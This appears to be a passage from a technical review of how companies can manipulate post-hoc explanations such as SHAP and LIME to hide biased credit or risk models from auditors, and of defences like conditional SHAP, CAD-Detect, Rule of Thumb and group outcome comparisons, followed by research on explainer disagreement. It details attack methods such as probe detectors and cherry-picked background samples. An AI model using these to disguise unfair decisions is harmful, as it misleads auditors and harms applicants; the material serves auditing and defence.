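Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, point out that exact conditional SHAP gives the same attributions to any two models that agree on all real data, because it never uses their outputs on other inputs. An innocuous branch that handles only unrealistic inputs would therefore not affect the explanation.

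Researchers trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same predictions as the original on 98.5% of the data, but the interventional SHAP attribution for sex dropped to zero. Conditional SHAP gave similar explanations for both networks.

Conditional SHAP also counters a trick that requires no detector. If other features reveal an applicant's sex, the owner can delete the sex column and have the model reconstruct it from those features. Interventional SHAP then gives sex an attribution of zero, although the decisions have not changed. Conditional SHAP still gives sex its original attribution because it can credit features the model never uses, but it can also do this when the owner is hiding nothing.

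The exact conditional distributions are unknown, and in a dataset with many continuous features, hardly any two records match on even a few of them. Frye and colleagues therefore propose either training a generator or training a second network to predict the model's output from incomplete records.

Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, showed that a model's owner can manipulate conditional SHAP too. They built a biased income model and changed its behaviour on unusual inputs without changing its predictions on over 99% of test records. This cut the conditional SHAP attribution for sex by more than half, and distorted interventional SHAP even more.

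Conditional SHAP can be manipulated because some records are rarer than others. It averages the model's output over records that share the applicant's known values. When that combination of values is rare, every record in the average is rare too, so the owner can change the output for all of them with little effect on the model's overall predictions.

The attack on the version that uses a second network is less worrying, because it altered that network instead of the model under audit. An auditor could prevent this by training the second network and keeping control of it. The sampling version has no such easy fix, and it needs about 10 to 100 times as many model runs as other ways of filling in missing features.

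Their own alternative, Joint Baseline Shapley, multiplies the model's output for each probe by an estimate of how common such records are, so unrealistic probes count for little. The attribution for sex hardly changed under the same attack. However, the attributions add up to the difference between two predictions, each multiplied by its record's estimated density, which is harder to explain to a rejected applicant. The experiment also didn't test whether an owner could attack the density estimate. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) proposes another compromise, which restricts the interventional approach to the region where real data lie.

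Most users of the SHAP library don't get this protection. In *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022) note that most of the library's methods are interventional, except its tree explainer when the user supplies no background data. Even that exception is doubtful, because Frye and colleagues found that TreeSHAP's results were closer to those of interventional SHAP than to those of conditional SHAP.

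### Detecting the change in behaviour

Carmichael and Scheirer's main defence checks whether the model's decisions on the explainer's probes are consistent with its decisions on real records, without changing the probes. If a model rejects almost every real applicant of a certain kind but accepts a probe that closely resembles them, something may be wrong. The auditor needs a collection of realistic records and the model's final decision on each, but not its probabilities or internals.

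Their anomaly detector, KNN-CAD, works like this:

1. The auditor submits the realistic records and notes the decisions.
2. For each new input, the detector finds the k most similar records in that collection.
3. It calculates a typical distance to the neighbours that received the same decision as the new input, d_same, and to those that received the other decision, d_other.
4. It gives the input the score

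$$s = \frac{d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{same}} + d_{\text{other}}}$$

In the example of the lender that refuses every woman, a probe based on a woman with light instalments goes to the innocuous branch, which accepts it. The probe is at a distance of 1 from the refused women in the collection and 3 from the accepted men, so its score is 1/(3 + 1) = 0.25. If the model had refused the probe, as it refuses similar real women, the score would have been 0.75.

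CAD-Detect uses these scores to judge the whole model. It scores some real records that the auditor held back, generates probes around them and scores those as well. It then calculates the difference between the areas under the two groups' cumulative score distributions. A large difference means that probes get low scores much more often than real records do.

| Dataset | LIME, no attack | LIME, attack | SHAP, no attack | SHAP, attack |
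|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.11 | 0.30 | −0.02 | 0.20 to 0.25 |
| German Credit | 0.07 | 0.18 | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.12 to 0.13 |

For SHAP, any threshold between 0.00 and 0.12 separates the attacks from the other models. For LIME, the threshold has to lie between 0.11 and 0.12. Carmichael and Scheirer report that they caught every attack without a false alarm. This is true for thresholds within those ranges, but an auditor would have to choose one in advance. With LIME, a threshold of 0.10 would have wrongly flagged the COMPAS model as an attack, and 0.13 would have missed both attacks on Communities and Crime.

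The finding of no false alarms is also based on only three unattacked models per explainer, all of them simple rules. A complicated model can behave erratically on unrealistic inputs even if nobody designed it to, and might get a high score as a result.

CAD-Defend is meant to repair individual explanations. It discards probes whose scores fall below a threshold and generates new ones until the explainer has enough. Carmichael and Scheirer measured how well the resulting rankings matched the features the biased rule used. For LIME on COMPAS with two decoys, this measure fell from 0.31 to 0.10 under attack, and the defence brought it back to 0.31. For SHAP, it fell from 0.29 to 0.24, and the defence raised it only to 0.26.

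The detector needs few real records, and its performance on COMPAS hardly dropped when it had only a tenth of the data. The number of queries is a bigger problem, since explaining a whole test set can take millions. The researchers advise auditors to send queries slowly to avoid arousing suspicion.

The CAD-Detect paper assumes that the model's owner doesn't know when the audit is happening. It doesn't test an owner who knows about CAD-Detect or who uses the innocuous branch only occasionally. An informed owner might, for example, make the two branches agree on probes close to real records and differ only further away. The method is available as research code, separate from the main LIME and SHAP packages.

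### Multiplying LIME by SHAP

LIME and SHAP fail in different ways, so combining them might make it harder for a model's owner to manipulate the explanations. Chauhan and colleagues first repeated the COMPAS experiment with the original code and got nearly identical results. LIME failed sharply once the detector's F1 score passed 0.75, while SHAP failed gradually from about 0.5.

SHLIME, a combined explainer, multiplies each feature's LIME value by its SHAP value. Its accuracy stayed above 0.8 until the F1 score of the attack's detector reached about 0.75, then declined more gradually than LIME's. SHLIME therefore resists attacks that use mediocre detectors better than LIME does, but an attack with a good detector still fools it.

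Multiplying the LIME and SHAP values also seems a poor way to combine them. If LIME gives race a value of zero, the product is zero however much weight SHAP gives race. Two negative values produce a positive one, so the direction of the effect can be lost. The products also no longer have to add up to a set total, so they lose completeness, the property that gave SHAP some resistance to manipulation. An auditor who read both explanations separately would keep all of this information.

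Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that they tested SHLIME only against detectors built for LIME or SHAP. They intended to build one for SHLIME itself but found the task too large, and they did not check how well SHLIME explains honest models. An owner could presumably train one detector on both kinds of probe. SHLIME is experimental, and mainstream packages do not offer it.

### Explanations without probes

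An auditor can avoid sending a model probes that it might detect by recording its decisions about real cases, training a second model to imitate them and running SHAP on the imitation. Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, tried this with an earlier audit of Amazon's product rankings. Their five imitations were almost equally accurate, at 69% to 72%, but SHAP gave different feature importances depending on which one they used. Amazon could therefore blame an unwelcome finding on the choice of imitation.

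The Rule of Thumb method measures how much each feature value helps to predict the model's decision. It fits a single formula to all the recorded decisions. The formula adds up a learned contribution from each feature, and this contribution is the feature's attribution. During fitting, the method repeatedly hides a random selection of features so that the formula gives a reasonable estimate however few features are available.

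Rawal and colleagues ran ten versions of the 2020 attack on credit and criminal-justice data. Rule of Thumb ranked the sensitive feature first in more than 89% of explanations in every experiment, and in 100% of them in six experiments. LIME and SHAP did so in more than 5% of explanations in only one experiment.

These models were built to fool LIME and SHAP, so the test did not include an opponent who knew about Rule of Thumb. Still, a better detector alone would not let the owner change a Rule of Thumb explanation. The owner would have to change the decisions about real people or tamper with the records.

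Rule of Thumb's weakness is that it can assign importance to a feature that helps to predict a decision without causing it, even if the model never received that feature. If a lender decides by income, and income differs by race, Rule of Thumb may assign some importance to race. An auditor therefore can't use Rule of Thumb alone to prove that a model uses race directly. The code is public but new, and it is not part of the standard LIME or SHAP packages.

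### Comparing outcomes for real people

The comparison between groups that Huang and Hooker recommend doesn't use an explanation at all. Suppose a lender refuses every Black applicant and accepts every white one, but uses a probe-detecting model whose innocuous branch looks only at loan instalments. An auditor collects the decisions on 200 real applicants and also runs LIME on each:

| Applicants | Number | Refused | Feature LIME ranks first |
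|---|---|---|---|
| Black, heavy instalments | 40 | 40 | Instalments |
| Black, light instalments | 60 | 60 | Instalments |
| White, heavy instalments | 40 | 0 | Instalments |
| White, light instalments | 60 | 0 | Instalments |

The lender refused every Black applicant and no white applicants. It refused half of the applicants with heavy instalments and half of those with light ones, so instalments made no difference. Comparing these refusal rates reveals the racial rule and shows that LIME's explanation is wrong.

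Testing models for bias across groups is already common, unlike the other defences, and toolkits such as AI Fairness 360 and Aequitas are built for it. The test still works when the model's owner knows exactly how it is done, because passing it honestly requires treating the groups more equally.

A model's owner can still cheat if they supply the data for the audit. Laberge and colleagues cite earlier work showing that an owner can assemble a dataset that makes an unfair model look fair. An auditor would do better to get records of decisions from another source, such as the applicants themselves.

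A gap can also have a legitimate cause. Laberge and colleagues give the example of a job that involves carrying heavy objects, where a rule based only on height and muscle mass would still hire men and women at different rates. The auditor can compare people who are similar in the ways that matter, as the table does for instalments, but with dozens of features there may be few close matches.

### Who chooses the background data

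In the audit that Laberge and colleagues describe, the auditor finds such a gap and the company attributes it to legitimate features. The auditor then uses SHAP to divide the gap among the features, using one group as the background data for the other. For privacy reasons, the company supplies only a sample of records from each group.

The company manipulates the explanation by choosing the background records, without changing its model. It first calculates how much each possible record would contribute to the sensitive feature's attribution. It then favours records that make the attribution small, while keeping the model's outputs for the sample similar to its outputs for the whole group. The outputs need to be similar because the auditor has them for the whole group and uses two statistical tests to check whether the sample looks random.

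Laberge and colleagues ran 46 of these attacks on four datasets, with samples of 200 records. The attacks typically cut the sensitive feature's attribution by about 90% on COMPAS and a bank-marketing dataset, and by about 50% on a census-income dataset and Communities and Crime. The auditor's tests consistently failed to detect the manipulation.

CAD-Detect wouldn't help here, because the model treats probes and real records alike. The auditor can fix the problem by drawing the random sample or using all the records. This needs no new software, since SHAP users can already supply their own background data. However, the company has to give the auditor access to the full dataset.

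### Access to the model and its training data

Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja want the law to guarantee inspectors access to the training data of sensitive models, partly so that they can build good generators. Current access may be narrower. Rawal and colleagues read Article 74 of the EU AI Act as letting regulators see test data and the model's outputs, but not always run the model on new inputs. Test data and outputs would be enough for an outcome comparison or Rule of Thumb, but not for LIME or KernelSHAP, which need to run the model on new inputs.

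With a full copy of the model, an auditor could run any test in private, and the owner could neither alter the outputs nor see the auditor's queries. The copy would not make the bias obvious, however. A two-part model with a separate detector might look suspicious to anyone who inspected it, but the altered networks in Frye et al. and Yeh et al. have no separate branch to find.

The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that an owner can disguise an unfair model even when the model's predictions are public, as long as the auditor relies on post-hoc explanations and doesn't inspect the model directly.

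Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that a model owner who supplies the explanations may not need an attack. Their reason is that a decision usually has no single correct explanation, so others have no standard for contesting the one the owner chooses.

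## How often explainers disagree

A company can only pick a flattering explanation if different explainers give conflicting attributions for the same model and the same prediction, and they often do. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) call this the disagreement problem. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* provides the fullest evidence of it. They interviewed data scientists, compared six explainers on four datasets, and asked people to choose between conflicting explanations.

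### What data scientists count as disagreement

The 25 data scientists worked for American technology and finance companies and used explainers such as LIME, SHAP and gradient methods in their daily work. Twenty-two (88%) almost always ran several explainers on the same prediction, and 21 (84%) said they had often seen explainers disagree.

The 84% is a share of people, so it doesn't measure the share of predictions with conflicting explanations. Someone who explains hundreds of predictions a month will see many conflicts even if they are fairly uncommon.

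Hardly any interviewees compared attribution values, and all but one thought that values from different explainers were not comparable, because LIME reports the coefficients of a formula while SHAP divides a prediction among the features. They usually looked at the top five to ten features, and most saw a conflict if two explainers listed different features (84%), gave them opposite signs (76%) or put them in a different order (72%). 64% also checked the relative order of particular features, such as salary and credit score. One interviewee described a refused loan for which one explainer showed a past bankruptcy counting towards refusal and another showed it counting towards approval.

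### Six measures of agreement

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Four of them compare the top k features of two explanations, meaning the k features with the largest attributions regardless of sign. Suppose two explainers account for the same refused loan like this:

| Rank | Explainer A | Explainer B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Debt (+) | Debt (+) |
| 2 | Income (+) | Age (+) |
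| 3 | Age (−) | Savings (+) |

Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that appear in both lists. Rank agreement counts only those that also have the same position. If T_A and T_B are the two sets of top features,

$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|T_A \cap T_B|}{k} = \frac{2}{3}, \qquad \text{rank agreement} = \frac{|\{s \in T_A \cap T_B : \text{rank}_A(s) = \text{rank}_B(s)\}|}{k} = \frac{1}{3}$$

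Debt and age appear in both lists, but only debt has the same rank. Sign agreement counts shared features with the same sign, and signed rank agreement counts only those that also have the same rank. Both are also 1/3 here, because one explainer shows the applicant's age helping and the other shows it hurting.

The other two measures work on any set of features the user chooses. Rank correlation is Spearman's coefficient,

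$$r = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where d_i is the difference between feature i's two ranks and n is the number of features. It is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of all pairs of features that both explainers put in the same order.

A high score on one measure can mean less than a low score on another. The COMPAS data in this study have seven features, and Krishna and colleagues compared the top five. Two explainers that ranked the features and chose the signs at random would get these scores on average:

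| Measure | Average score by chance |
|---|---|
| Feature agreement | 0.71 |
| Sign agreement | 0.36 |
| Rank agreement | 0.14 |
| Signed rank agreement | 0.07 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 0.50 |
| Rank correlation | 0 |

On COMPAS, a feature agreement of 0.7 would therefore be no evidence that two explainers agree, while a rank agreement of 0.7 would be strong evidence. The explainers in the experiment scored somewhat higher on feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement than on the other measures, but random rankings would show the same pattern.

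### Tables, news and photographs

The experiment used four datasets: COMPAS (a version with 4,937 defendants), German Credit (with 20 features), a collection of news sentences and a set of photographs. The researchers trained a logistic regression, a neural network, a random forest and a set of gradient-boosted trees on each of the first two datasets. They trained another neural network to sort the news by topic and used an existing network, ResNet-18, to label the photographs. They mention eight models in their abstract, though this list adds up to ten.

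The comparison covered LIME, KernelSHAP, Gradient, Gradient times Input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. These six explainers form 15 pairs. Tree models have no gradients, so only LIME and KernelSHAP could be compared on them.

Random noise is not the main reason for the disagreement they found. They increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing much, or used far more samples than earlier work recommended. On COMPAS, KernelSHAP used all 128 possible masks.

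For the COMPAS neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs of explainers had a negative rank correlation for multiple defendants. For those defendants, the features that one explainer ranked high tended to rank low for the other. The average correlation for these pairs was not necessarily negative.

Rank agreement fell as the researchers compared longer lists. Random rankings would agree at a rate of 1/7 whatever the list's length, so the fall suggests that the explainers agreed more about the first place than about the lower ones. The disagreement may therefore matter less to a user who only wants the main reason for a prediction.

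The gradient methods fell into two groups. Gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Gradient times Input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but each method disagreed strongly with both methods in the other group. A user who ran only Gradient and SmoothGrad would get two similar explanations and might wrongly take the second as confirmation of the first.

The explainers disagreed more on German Credit than on COMPAS, possibly because German Credit has more features to rank. They disagreed at least as much on the neural networks as on the simpler logistic regressions.

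Explainers disagreed severely on the news sentences, where each word is a feature. The researchers compared each explainer's top 11 words, about a quarter of an average sentence. Most pairs of explainers had a rank agreement below 0.1, meaning that typically at most about one of the 11 words had the same position in both lists. Some pairs agreed more on which words belonged in the list, regardless of position, with agreement reaching 0.61 for Gradient and Gradient times Input.

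The photographs produced both the highest and the lowest agreement between explainers. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole segments of each image, such as the outline of an object, had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001, which is no better than chance.

Krishna and colleagues suggest that the size of the units could explain this contrast. Size probably matters, since two explainers can disagree in far fewer ways about a few segments than about thousands of pixels. But the comparison changed the explainers as well as the units. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad also disagreed strongly on COMPAS, which has no pixels, so some of the gap likely comes from the methods themselves.

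### How people chose between explanations

In the last part of the study, 25 people (13 from universities and 12 from industry) each looked at five pairs of explanations for the COMPAS neural network, drawn as bar charts of all seven features. They said how much the two explanations in each pair agreed and, if they saw any disagreement, which one they would rely on.

Participants judged that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed in 68% of cases. The paper's main text describes the examples as showing various levels of agreement, but according to an appendix, the researchers chose, for each pair of explainers, the defendant whose two explanations had the highest rank correlation. If the appendix is right, participants saw unusually favourable examples and still thought that most of them disagreed.

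Participants picked KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements in which it appeared, and Gradient times Input in only 7.0%. In 38% of cases they answered "it depends". Their reasons fell into three main groups:

- One method was better in general, for instance because its theory was more rigorous or its paper was newer (33%).
- One explanation matched their intuition better (32%).
- LIME and SHAP were the right tools for tables of data (23%).

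The charts named the explainers, so people could choose by reputation without studying the bars. Of the reasons people gave for choosing Integrated Gradients, 86% were about its paper being better. Measuring how much of KernelSHAP's lead came from its explanations would require an experiment with the names removed.

Choosing between explanations by intuition is also risky, because the one that looks wrong may be the one that reveals an unreasonable model. One participant noticed that Gradient times Input treated only sensitive features such as age and race as important, and thought this could be a sign of bias in the data. An auditor would want to investigate that possibility.

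The study's most quoted result is that 86% of practitioners had no principled way to resolve disagreements, a figure that represents 12 of 14 people. Of the 25 participants, 20 had used explainers at work, and 19 of them answered the question about disagreement. Fourteen said they had encountered it in their own work, and three of the other five said they had not really paid attention to the issue. The 12 consist of seven who followed personal rules of thumb, such as using a favourite method, and five who had no answer.

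The remaining two proposed measuring how faithful each explanation was. This is more principled, although *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping* points out that faithfulness measures can be inconsistent too.

Even if the 14 had been a random sample of practitioners, the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from about 60% to 96%. The safer conclusion is that many practitioners lack a good method, not that 86% do. The journal version, which has the same title (Krishna et al., 2024), is more cautious. The 2022 abstract reported that there did not seem to be any principled, established approach, whereas the 2024 abstract reports that practitioners "often employ ad hoc heuristics".

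### Whether agreement is a good sign

A year before the first version of that paper, Neely, Schouten and colleagues found low agreement between explainers of text models in *Order in the Court* (2021). They compared LIME, Integrated Gradients, two versions of SHAP for neural networks, and DeepLIFT, which traces the difference from a baseline back through the network. They used 500 examples from each of five text datasets and tested the explainers on a BiLSTM, an older design that reads a text in both directions, and DistilBERT, a small Transformer.

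The study measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of word pairs that two explainers rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Tau averaged 0.27, so the explainers ordered about 63% of pairs the same way, compared with 50% by chance. The average was 0.43 for the BiLSTM but 0.11 for DistilBERT.

Some pairs of explainers agreed closely on one type of model and hardly at all on another. On a set of film-review sentences, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT had a tau of 0.87 when they explained the BiLSTM and 0.05 when they explained DistilBERT. Someone who tested the two methods only on the BiLSTM could have thought them practically interchangeable.

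At the time, some researchers treated agreement with established explainers as evidence that a new method was good. Neely and colleagues argue against this because a complicated model may have several equally faithful rankings of its inputs, and nobody knows in advance which established explainer, if any, should be the standard. They conclude from the low agreement scores only that users can't swap one explainer for another, not that the explainers are wrong.

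*How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) takes nearly the opposite position, proposing that an explanation should count as robust only if different methods with the same goal produce it. Methods prone to different kinds of error are unlikely to make the same mistake, so a shared answer deserves more confidence. *XALIGN* (2026) applies similar reasoning to the German Credit dataset. TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME gave coherent results for loan duration, loan amount and checking account status, but they differed on the size or even the direction of the effect for some other features and ranges of values.

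Agreement between explainers is good evidence that they are right when the methods have different weaknesses. But LIME and KernelSHAP share an important weakness: both depend on the model's outputs for unrealistic inputs. If those outputs are misleading, the two can agree and both be wrong. Disagreement is also hard to interpret. Sarpong and Commey argue that many of the methods people compare calculate different quantities, so it would be strange if they agreed.

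Explainers still disagree on newer models. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) used LIME and a version of Integrated Gradients to rank sets of explanations on 10,880 commonsense questions. The two methods ranked the same explanation first only about a fifth of the time, although their overall rankings agreed moderately.

### The same explainer with different settings

Even a single explainer can give different answers from one run to the next. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, kept the model and the input fixed and ran KernelSHAP five times, each with a new random sample of 100 background records. They chose 100 because SHAP's tutorials widely use that number.

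The largest differences came from a neural network trained on Give Me Some Credit, a dataset about borrowers. The top feature differed in 42.9% of comparisons between two runs for the same borrower. A lender could therefore give a refused applicant a different main reason just by rerunning the explainer. SHAP was much steadier on German Credit and a small diabetes dataset, where the usual top feature ranked first in 96% to 97% of runs.

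The attributions changed little between runs, so many of these reversals probably involved features that were almost tied. In such cases, two or three features mattered about equally, but a ranked list doesn't show this. The order still matters if the lender tells the applicant only the top feature.

When Hwang and colleagues replaced the random sample with cluster centres, the runs became much more consistent, but the results often differed from those based on the full training data. A user who judged the explainer only by its consistency would therefore have chosen the worse option. For a decision tree on the borrower data, the top three features differed from the full-data results by more than the researchers' chance-based threshold in 89% of comparisons with cluster centres and 6% with random samples.

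More background records or more runs would help, but both would add computing time. One run over the 9,000 test borrowers already took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor.

Users also have to decide how to alter the input, and Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, show that the explanation can depend heavily on this choice. They studied a neural network that finds flooded areas in satellite radar images. Their explainer covers one patch of an image at a time and measures how the probability of water changes in the rest of the area the network had marked as flooded. If the probability falls, the patch supported the prediction, and if it rises, the patch counted against it.

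They varied the size and shape of the patches and tried five ways of filling them. Large squares produced larger scores but mixed up whatever they covered, so a narrow river could get a different score from the one it got when the patch followed its banks. The choice of filling had even stranger effects:

| What replaced each patch | What the explanation showed |
|---|---|
| The lowest value in the image channel | Mostly positive scores, usually higher for land than for water |
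| The average value of land | Water supported the prediction in some groups of images and counted against it in others |
| The patch's own pixels, shuffled | The boundaries between water and land mattered most |

The other two fillings, a random value based on the surroundings and a patch from another image, mostly gave results similar to those from filling with the average value of land.

The lowest value causes trouble because water looks dark in radar images. Covering land with very dark pixels both removes information about the land and adds something that looks like water, and the explainer can't separate the two effects.

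In one group of images with wide rivers, water supported the prediction and land counted against it when the researchers filled the patches with the average value of land. When they shuffled the pixels instead, the explanation reversed, although the network and the images were the same. Someone who saw only one of these maps would not know that the other method gave the opposite result.

Schlegel and Hänsch then removed the supposedly most important regions first, to see whether the network's predictions got worse. In the same group of images, the map based on the average value of land did well on this check. The overlap between predicted and real water, where 1 is perfect, fell to about 0.3 after they removed 30% of the most relevant regions. With the map based on the lowest value, the overlap held up until they had removed about 70%. But no filling was best for every kind of image, and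 the check depends on how the researchers remove a region.

The study covers one network and one task, and it gives no overall figure for how often the maps conflicted. It is good evidence that a seemingly technical setting can reverse an explanation, but not that this happens in most applications.

### Different models that make the same prediction

All of these comparisons varied the explainer or its settings but kept the model the same. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) instead asked whether two models that make the same prediction for the same person also get the same explanation. Conflicting explanations don't necessarily mean that an explainer has failed, because two models can reach the same decision in different ways.

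Thackshanaramana trained four kinds of tree model and a logistic regression on 24 datasets, kept the cases where all five models predicted the same class, and used SHAP to explain each prediction. This gave 93,510 comparisons between pairs of models. At least one of the top three features differed in 76.8% of the comparisons, and the two models shared none of their top three in 8.0%. The rank correlation between the two explanations was below 0.5 in 35.4%.

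The 76.8% is less alarming than it sounds, because even a swap between the third and fourth features counts. The COMPAS and census results are more striking. For defendants whom both models labelled high-risk, the main reason in the explanations was prior convictions for XGBoost, a popular tree model, and age for the logistic regression. On census income data, sex was one of the usual top three features for the logistic regression but not for XGBoost. A fairness audit based on SHAP might therefore question one model and pass the other, even though both made the same predictions for the people compared.

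Explanations of tree models agreed more with each other (average rank correlation 0.68) than with explanations of the logistic regression (0.42). Thackshanaramana concludes that the type of model determines the explanation. But the study used TreeSHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP for the logistic regression, and the two can define a missing feature differently. When it used LIME for all the models on five of the datasets, the gap in correlation shrank from 0.26 to 0.08. Thackshanaramana attributes this to LIME's use of linear formulas, but some of the original gap may have come from using two versions of SHAP.

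A second experiment was meant to show that random variation in training did not cause the disagreement. Pairs of XGBoost models with different random seeds had a rank correlation of 1.000, compared with 0.37 for XGBoost and logistic regression. But XGBoost does not use the seed with its default settings, so the experiment probably compared each model with a copy of itself. The correlation between neural networks, whose training does depend on the seed, was below 0.5 in 34.4% of comparisons.

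*Position* (2026) cites similar trouble in medical imaging, where maps of the important regions were consistently hard to reproduce across network designs. But equally good models can also have similar explanations. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) examined 27 models from two families that predicted wine quality almost equally well, and found that they had the same top feature for nearly every wine. The paper notes that the wine data are comparatively simple and may contain little redundancy, which would leave the models few other ways to reach the same predictions.

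## Why explainers disagree about the same prediction

Explainers can disagree even about a model that hides nothing. Take one that calculates its score as

$$f(a, b) = 3a + b$$

and an input with a = 1 and b = 5, which scores 8. Common explainers give three different explanations:

| Explainer | Attribution of a | Attribution of b |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 1 |
| Gradient times Input, or SHAP with a baseline of (0, 0) | 3 | 5 |
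| SHAP with a baseline of (2, 1) | −3 | 4 |

The top feature is a in the first row and b in the second, and the attribution of a is negative in the third. These explanations conflict badly by the measures in the previous section, but every number in the table is correct because each row measures something different about the formula. Much of the disagreement on real models has the same cause.

### Slope or contribution

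The gradient gives the slope for each feature. Raising a by one unit raises the score by 3, and raising b by one unit raises it by 1. Gradient times Input multiplies each slope by the feature's value to get that feature's contribution to the score, which is 3 × 1 = 3 for a and 1 × 5 = 5 for b. A refused loan applicant might want the slopes, to see which change would move the score fastest, or the contributions, to see what makes up the current score.

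LIME can produce both kinds. If it adds random noise to the unscaled feature values, its coefficients are close to (3, 1). If it switches features off by setting them to zero, it fits one coefficient per switch and gets (3, 5).

Slopes also depend on units. If we record b in units a tenth of the size, its value becomes 50. To produce the same scores, the model now needs a weight of 0.1 on b, so the slope of b falls from 1 to 0.1 while its contribution stays at 5. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, argue that an attribution should not change when a temperature is converted from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Slopes change under such a conversion, while contributions stay the same if the baseline is converted too.

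This difference explains the two groups of gradient methods that Krishna and colleagues found. Gradient and SmoothGrad return slopes, while Gradient times Input and Integrated Gradients return contributions.

### The baseline

SHAP measures contributions from a baseline. At (0, 0) the toy model scores 0, so the attributions have to add up to 8. At (2, 1) it scores 7, so they have to add up to 1. The input's a is one unit below that baseline, which costs 3 points, and its b is four units above, which adds 4. For any linear model, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, give the interventional SHAP attribution as

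$$\phi_i = \beta_i\,(x_i - \mu_i)$$

where β_i is the feature's weight, x_i its value and μ_i its average in the background data. A lender could truthfully tell an applicant that a raised the score, compared with having none of it, or that a lowered the score, compared with the average customer.

Even two features with the same weight and value can get different attributions. Sundararajan and Najmi describe a model that adds two numbers, each either 1 or 2, and an input where both are 2. If the first number is 2 in 90% of records and the second in only 10%, SHAP gives 0.1 to the first and 0.9 to the second. They count this as a failure of symmetry. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, disagree, arguing that a rare value does more than a common one to set a prediction apart from the average. Their reply works well for explaining why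 this prediction is unusual, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know how the model treats the two numbers.

Sarpong and Commey cite earlier work in which switching the Integrated Gradients baseline from zero to the mean could reverse the sign of most features' attributions. They call this a failure only if researchers leave the baseline unstated or present the result as definitive. That standard is fair to researchers, but a refused applicant seldom gets to choose the baseline.

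### The size of the neighbourhood

The slopes of 3a + b are the same everywhere, but the slopes of most models change with the input. In the earlier example of an output that rises until its input reaches 1 and then stays flat, the slope at an input of 2 is zero. SmoothGrad with noise of standard deviation 0.2 also gives a slope of almost zero there, because its noisy copies of the input almost never fall where the output is rising. With a standard deviation of 1, about 14% of them do, and the average slope is 0.14.

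Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, build a general account of explainers around this idea. They show that eight popular methods all fit a linear formula g to the model f near an input x₀, by solving

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}}\; \ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)$$

Here ξ is the random change that turns the input into a probe, 𝒵 is the distribution of those changes, and ℓ is the mismatch between model and formula. The methods differ only in 𝒵 and ℓ:

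| Explainer | How it changes the input | What the formula has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Adds vanishingly small noise | The model's slopes |
| SmoothGrad | Adds larger noise | The model's slopes |
| C-LIME, a variant of LIME | Adds larger noise | The model's outputs |
| Gradient times Input | Scales the whole input by just under 1 | The model's slopes |
| Integrated Gradients | Scales the whole input by anything from 0 to 1 | The model's slopes |
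| LIME | Switches features off, with most weight on near-copies | The model's outputs |
| KernelSHAP | Switches features off, with Shapley weights | The model's outputs |
| Occlusion | Switches one feature at a time | The model's outputs |

Han and colleagues argue that explainers disagree because they approximate the model over different neighbourhoods and penalise different errors. They also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. However well an explanation matches the model in one neighbourhood, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least as large as the worst error of the best single formula for the whole model. For a linear model that bound is zero, so the theorem doesn't imply any error. The more nonlinear the model, the worse an explanation fitted in one neighbourhood can be in another.

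To choose among methods, they propose checking whether each explainer returns the model's own weights when the model is linear. (3, 1) passes this check and (3, 5) fails, so for continuous data they recommend Gradient, SmoothGrad, C-LIME, or a version of Integrated Gradients that doesn't multiply by the input. The check is useful for someone who wants slopes, but it comes close to assuming that an explanation should consist of slopes, and the method that returns (3, 5) isn't designed to compute them. The framework also sets KernelSHAP's baseline to zero, so it offers little guidance on background data or correlated features.

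In one of their experiments, which explainers did best depended largely on the choice of test. The researchers took a neural network that predicts life expectancy, altered the features that each explainer ranked lowest, and measured how much the prediction changed, with a smaller change counting as better. LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient times Input did best when the researchers set those features to zero, while Gradient and SmoothGrad did best when the researchers added noise to them.

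### Interactions

Two features can have a joint effect that neither has alone, and explainers share it out differently. In the toy credit model from the first section, high debt adds 0.4 to the rejection probability of someone with a decent income and 0.6 to that of someone with a low one. Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, distinguish three ways of counting:

| What the explainer counts | Debt | Income | Sum |
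|---|---|---|---|
| Pure effect: the feature on its own | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Partial effect: an equal share of the joint effect, as in SHAP | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
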